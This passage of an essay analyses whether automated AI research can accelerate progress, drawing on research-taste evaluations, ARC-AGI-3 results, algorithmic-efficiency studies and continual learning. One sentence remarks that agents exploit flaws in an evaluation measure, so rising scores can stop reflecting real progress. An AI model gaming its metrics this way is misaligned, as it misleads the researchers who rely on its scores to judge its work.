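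When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability that improving taste alone could sustain acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that their tasks represent taste at the frontier.

The latter assumption is doubtful. The tasks were designed to give quick feedback and easily verified results. Nobody had to decide whether to spend a month of a large cluster's time on one run, or how to interpret a small experiment whose results might not hold at full scale. Most importantly, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. Their definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but TasteVal measures only the design and interpretation of experiments.

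There is also some evidence from real projects. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude and human researchers proposed in research sessions. Opus 4.7's step was judged better in 50% of cases, and Mythos's in 60%. These were again choices within a project already under way.

### Work without a clear score

In METR's latest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. They added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving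 exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

In one of the tasks that depend on judgment, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. No program can judge whether an evaluation is good. Its designer has to decide which ability matters, find a task that requires it, and anticipate how a model might score well without having it.

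In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This skill matters for AI research because a lab considering an untested idea has mostly arguments to go on. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5, alongside a task about training a language model faster.

The models are improving at this work too. A year ago METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates designs from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being useful to METR's own staff. Newsroom America adds that Matt Putz, one of the evaluators, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A modest improvement is hard to distinguish from luck when there are only a handful of expert ratings instead of thousands of automatic scores.

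*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. The 77% is fairly low, given that the researchers discussed their disagreements first and the test kept only judgments they felt strongly about. A commenter objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more effort.

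In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and, instead of asking for opinions, compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the research but fell far behind on specific approaches. In TasteVal, a model chose specific approaches better than experts did, but it could run an experiment and revise its plan, while the models in IdeaTaste had to commit to their proposals without testing them. Wen and colleagues saw the same thing when they had Claude write its ideas in advance.

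IdeaTaste is also limited as a test of originality, because a model would get no credit for proposing an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026.

Political science is a useful comparison because researchers there can't check a study by running it overnight. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models from 2026 had better designs than Snyder's, partly because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events happen to make it possible to tell cause from coincidence.

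Some of that advantage arises because many of Snyder's papers are decades old. However, the graders still mostly preferred Snyder on the importance of the question. That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since his papers were already famous and theirs were unfiltered first proposals. The graders also didn't consistently agree on which questions were valuable, so it isn't clear what a model would have to do to be preferred.

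Labs divide work between people and AI in much the same way. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still made the larger choices. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

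### Is judgment a skill or a matter of checking?

One explanation for these results is that judgment is a learned skill, and models are weaker at it only because they have had less practice. People acquire taste by watching experiments succeed and fail. Published papers are a poor source of it because they leave out most of the failures. Agents can record everything, including dead ends, and Wen and colleagues suggest training later agents on these logs. A lab whose agents run thousands of experiments a day would soon record more of this experience than any researcher gets in a career. The knowledge production loop would then produce taste as it does other crystallized skills.

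The other explanation is that models succeed to the extent that their work can be checked. Labs train them by trial and error on problems with verifiable answers, and the resulting skill may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can verify answers automatically. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, though there was too little early data to be sure.

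TasteVal can't distinguish between the two, because a model with real taste and a model that is only good at exploiting quick feedback would both do well on it. The political science results are more informative. No computer can verify a study design in that field, yet models went from losing nearly every comparison to winning most of them, which is evidence against the strict version of the checking view. METR's year of improvement in evaluation design is weaker evidence against it.

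A looser version of this claim fits the evidence better. Models may need only a standard that competent people share, and an automatic check is the strictest kind. If experts can recognise a good study design, a lab can collect their ratings and train a model on them. Where experts disagree, as Hall and Myers's graders did about questions, a model trained on their ratings learns little beyond their tastes.

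These explanations lead to different expectations about whether AI can choose new research directions well. If judgment is a learned skill, AI should eventually learn to do this too, but it will take longer because there are few examples to learn from. An agent can learn within minutes whether a code change helped, while the field may need years to learn whether a new direction was worthwhile. Scott Alexander's list of landmarks has four entries in about 75 years, which is too few to train a model on.

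The model would therefore have to apply judgment learned from small decisions to large ones, or learn from history. A lab could show it the literature up to some past year and reward it for picking the ideas that later mattered. This would give far more examples, but it could easily teach the model to conform. In 2016, a model rewarded for predicting what language-processing researchers would do next would have proposed more work on recurrent networks, which transformers soon replaced.

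If agents' success depends on being able to check results, they should keep getting better at research within a direction without getting much better at choosing one. They would be especially bad at recognising a promising direction if its early versions scored poorly, as a new paradigm's probably would against one that labs had tuned for years. People would still make the large choices, and Anthropic's current arrangement, where AI has roughly doubled the pace under human direction, could last for some time.

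People can also turn a large choice into a small one by inventing a good measure. For example, if a lab wants models that learn on the job and someone devises a reliable test of that ability, agents can search for methods that raise the score, much as they did with weak labels. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in their own field to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' work on that task.

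That weakness may matter less than it seems, since agents can run thousands of experiments using one good evaluation designed by a person. But agents exploit flaws in a measure, and someone has to notice when a rising score no longer reflects real progress. This is harder when the goal is vague. For example, an hour-long test of on-the-job learning might reward a model just for taking good notes, but a three-month test would give the agents only four results a year.

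Wen and colleagues also question whether automated research needs taste, or only enough variety. The answer depends on how much time and compute it takes to try a direction. Suppose a lab has twenty candidate directions, one of which works, and a researcher with good taste could narrow them down to five. If each takes a week on ten chips, the lab can try all twenty at once with 200 chips, and taste saves almost nothing. If each takes three months and a fifth of the lab's chips, trying all twenty takes a year, while trying the best five takes three months. Taste would therefore matter much less for a paradigm that can be tested with little compute, like the one Byrnes expects, than for one that works only in very large models.

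A variety of research directions helps only if it includes the right one. Benson-Tilsen would say it usually doesn't, because the ideas that matter come out of a long struggle with a problem. The weak-to-strong agents did surprise the researchers by succeeding in several directions expected to fail and by finding a few methods that seemed alien. But people had chosen the problem the agents worked on, which was how to learn from unreliable labels.

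## Whether faster algorithmic progress yields more adaptable agents

Even a lab that automated both its coding and its choice of experiments might not produce more adaptable models. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, and broad capabilities, which are useful across the wider world.

The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI can repeat it many times without learning to do other work, such as running a warehouse. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore the same, except that it applies to narrow capabilities rather than capabilities in general. The loop also improves broad capabilities, but those improvements don't drive further acceleration.

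Whether they accelerate too depends on passthrough, the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capabilities is

strength of the research loops + change in passthrough > 1

The loops' strength is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when efficiency rises by 1%, and the last term is the percentage by which passthrough changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loops have a strength of 1.2 and passthrough falls by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The sum is then 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15% but passthrough falls by 19%, so the broad capabilities that customers see grow about 7% more slowly than before, even though the lab's research is accelerating.

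Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate narrowly if scaling takes AI past people at optimising algorithms but a shortage of data holds it back elsewhere. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. The researchers call their clean division between optimising algorithms and other work a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also cover mathematics and most programming, because their answers are easy to check, and it might eventually extend to work that is harder to check.

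Broad capabilities are not quite the same as fluid ability. A lab that collected training data for a hundred trades could build a broadly useful AI that relies almost entirely on crystallized skill. Fluid ability might even be one of the narrow capabilities an automated lab needs. The lab can't sustain its own progress without adaptable AI if improving algorithms keeps raising problems unlike any that came before, but it can if most of the work is tuning against a score.

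### Growth spurts

Even inside a lab, AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses computing power both to generate a model's attempts at problems and to update the model afterwards. If the two costs simply add up, then

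1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

where *A* is the efficiency of the whole process, *A*₁ that of the updates and *A*₂ that of the attempts. When both start at 1, the total cost is 2. Now suppose AI finds ways to generate attempts 10 times as efficiently but does nothing for the updates. The cost falls to 1.1, so the whole process is 1.8 times as efficient. If attempts become 100 times as efficient, the cost is 1.01 and the overall gain is still only 2.0 times.

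The return on further work falls even faster. At the start, making attempts 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the hundredfold gain, another 1% improvement adds only 0.01%. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of time.

Some work also has a natural limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Architectures take more resources to check than kernels do, but the gains from a better one can be very large.

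Adaptability could be the neglected part of the sum. This is an interpretation, since Cunningham and colleagues' equation describes the computing cost of algorithms, not learning on the job. Suppose that deploying an AI system in a hospital's billing office costs $1 million for the office's share of training a capable model and another $1 million for teaching it the office's procedures. If automated research cuts the first cost to $10,000, the hospital still pays $1.01 million, because *A*₁, which here stands for how cheaply the system learns an unfamiliar job, hasn't changed.

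The equation may not describe this case well, because the two costs are probably connected. A more capable model often needs fewer examples, so work on general training could also lower the cost of teaching. The equation also implies that a lab would gain most from working on adaptability once general training is cheap. When general training costs $10,000, for example, halving the cost of teaching cuts the hospital's bill almost in half. If a growth spurt stalled, labs would therefore have a strong reason to work on adaptability, and a new spurt could follow if their agents were good at that work.

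### Where past gains came from

Past progress gives some idea of what automating routine research could achieve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes about a fifth of the gains in algorithmic efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. The transformer's contribution was a sevenfold improvement, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. The other four fifths came from other changes, which sounds encouraging for a lab with thousands of agents trying out changes.

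Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain the 2024 estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so some of the improvements were evidently solving the same problem.

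They found much larger gains in changes that matter more as models grow. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The other big change was in how labs divided computation between a larger model and more text. An influential 2020 rule put too much into size, and DeepMind's Chinchilla work corrected it in 2022. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the gains were:

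| Change | Gain in efficiency | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| All the other changes counted | about 2.6× | 1.4 |

The two large changes account for 88% of the doublings. If agents had tripled the doublings from all the other changes without affecting the large ones, the total would have risen from 11.7 to about 14.5. Models would have been almost seven times as efficient, which would have been very valuable to a lab, but progress on the logarithmic scale would have increased by less than a quarter.

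This breakdown extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model. The three gains multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues left out improvements in training data because they thought existing estimates were too uncertain, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models. The 88% figure is therefore a rough estimate, but the difference between easy and hard targets is a direct measurement and supports the idea that scale matters.

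If a few large changes account for most progress, agents that experiment on small models will miss much of it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as showing progress of 1.5 times a year in small models and 2.5 times at the frontier. Some of the frontier gain needed no new ideas, since a lab that already used transformers got more out of them each time it bought more chips. If the 2024 account is closer to the truth, a lab can make a lot of progress by automating the search for modest improvements.

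Both accounts measure only how efficiently a model can learn to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But a copy of GPT-2 trained that quickly would presumably be about as bad at learning a new job as the original.

Still, work on efficiency has produced adaptability before. Google researchers designed the transformer for translation and wanted it to train faster. Three years later, OpenAI found that a very large transformer, GPT-3, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. This ability didn't require a separate method. But it came from one of the large changes combined with a great deal of computing power, so it is stronger evidence for scaling up than for making small changes.

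### Three generations of puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure adaptability directly. In ARC-AGI-1, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

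The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. To get 100%, an AI must complete every level in no more actions than a typical person playing for the first time. A system that wins by trying everything therefore scores badly.

General models have now nearly solved the two older tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games came later and was much faster. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 took the lead with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best score in ARC Prize's standard set-up was 81.2% by early December.

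The set-up matters a great deal. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The same models do much better with it:

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
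| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best standard run of one of these models cost about $26,000 and its best run with the adapter cost about $19,000. Human test-takers received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Memory also replaced much of the reasoning. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. Apparently, once a model has worked out how a game behaves, it needs little further reasoning as long as it retains what it learned.

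With the adapter and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline came from roughly 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. On these games, AI now needs less experience than a typical person, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence in 2019.

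### What raised the scores

The standard set-up gives the clearest evidence about the models themselves, because the surrounding software stays the same. The best score rose from under 1% in March to 81.2% in December. Some of that gain may come from practice on similar games. Labs can't train on the test games, which ARC Prize keeps secret, but they can train on thousands like them, and outsiders don't know how much the labs have done this.

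Skill on one ARC-AGI test doesn't guarantee skill on the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did nearly as well on the older tests and scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. These models may have learned to solve grid puzzles without becoming much more adaptable. But long games also require skills that a single puzzle doesn't, such as keeping track of hundreds of moves, so the gap may partly reflect the models' size or the software they ran in.

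Developers have made large gains on the tests with systems trained specifically for them. In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning team generated many artificial puzzles and used test-time training, which adjusts the network on each puzzle before it answers. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, Faisal reports, and a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

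Such methods don't always carry over to harder puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The result is still interesting by Chollet's standard because the network had seen only about a thousand puzzles, whereas a general model scores far higher after training on a large part of the internet.

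Automated search has contributed less by itself. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It evolves short programs that explain a puzzle's examples, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53%, so search found some answers that the network had missed. Claude models helped Case and Danger with code and research. Sceptics doubt that AI can speed up work on approaches quite unlike language models, and this is a small example of it doing so.

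Software around the model greatly improved performance on ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system that has a language model write a game's rules as a program. Schema tests the program against everything that has happened so far in the game, corrects it, and uses it to plan. With no change to the model, Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Zeng and colleagues could study those games while designing Schema, so the hidden games would be a harder test.

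This is fairly good evidence that routine work can produce fluid ability. The computation-based definition of fluid intelligence includes the procedures a system uses to allocate its computation, and Schema is one. It is also ordinary software, which agents are good at writing. GPT-6 Astra partly built its own version when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another to predict where the guards would walk.

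The games are unusually well suited to this approach. Their rules are fixed and involve no randomness, so a short program can capture a game exactly, and a few moves will expose any mistake in the program. By contrast, a billing office's procedures are partly unwritten, and some depend on who is asking. ARC Prize says that success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't amount to AGI. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

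Scores on the games rose sharply in the same year that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, which fits the view that faster research makes AI more adaptable. But nobody has shown how much of the gain came from automated research. Human researchers designed the reinforcement learning and much of the software, and larger training runs probably helped too. Still, the scores are evidence against a strict version of the narrow story, in which research speeds up but the ability to handle unfamiliar problems hardly improves. Models improved more slowly on METR's judgment tasks, which suggests that the gains are uneven.

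### Learning that lasts

A model plays each game of ARC-AGI-3 in one session and carries nothing over to the next. Kokotajlo, Byrnes and Marblestone expect very different things from language models, but all three say that current models lack continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn in use.

The oldest obstacle is forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a digit, then trained it to add two. It soon got the earlier sums wrong. A network stores all its skills in the same connections, so training it on new examples also changes the connections that its earlier skills depend on.

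In 2017 DeepMind researchers proposed a partial remedy called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is the strength of connection *i*, θᵢ\* is its strength before the new training, and *F*ᵢ is an estimate of how much the old skills depend on it. A connection with an *F* of 10 can move only a tenth as far as one with an *F* of 0.1 for the same penalty, so most of the new learning goes into connections that mattered little before. If the setting λ is too low, the network forgets old skills, and if it is too high, the network can't learn new ones. A simpler remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, but the lab must still have suitable examples and pay to train on them again.

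Besides retaining what it learns, an adaptable system must learn from very few examples. An office worker may hear a correction only once, while a neural network usually needs to see a point many times and in several forms before applying it reliably. The system must also choose which experiences to learn from, since some of what it hears on the job will be wrong. If each customer's copy learns different things, the AI company has to store, test and run a separate version for each customer, and keep one customer's secrets out of another's version.

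Most of the practical progress in the ARC-AGI-3 results avoids these problems by improving performance without changing the network. The model writes notes, or the software around it preserves its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

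Notes could help an agent a lot in an ordinary job. An agent that received fifty corrections a day, at sixty words each, would have 180,000 words of them after sixty working days, which it could search quickly. Notes work well for facts, such as which account a supplier's invoices belong in, but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as noticing that an invoice looks wrong. Even with excellent notes, an agent may have to reason through a task the hundredth time much as it did the first, which takes time and money.

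Test-time training does change the network, but systems normally use it only for one puzzle or a batch of them. SOAR, which won second prize for papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, comes closer to lasting learning. Its language model writes programs to solve puzzles and improves them by evolutionary search, then trains on its own attempts. Even a failed program is useful for training, because it correctly solves some other puzzle. SOAR solved up to 52% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Like AlphaGo, it turned search results into crystallized skill and could check every attempt automatically.

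AI systems have found ways to use their memory better. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, with symbols for objects, controls and the order of planned moves. ARC Prize thought these notes were more precise than those of other models, but the model used the notation only for the game it was playing. The AI discoveries that experimenters have described in most detail are AlphaEvolve's faster kernels, the training changes found by Karpathy's agent, and Claude's methods for learning from unreliable labels. None of these lets a network keep learning after training ends.

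Agents could search for such a method if they had a quick test of lasting learning. ARC-AGI-3 could supply one if its designers let models carry what they learned from each game into the next. If the games shared some hidden rules, a system that retained what it learned would need fewer actions on the twentieth game than on the first, which good reasoning alone would not achieve. The test would take only hours, but it would not show whether a method that worked across twenty games would keep working over a year in a billing office.
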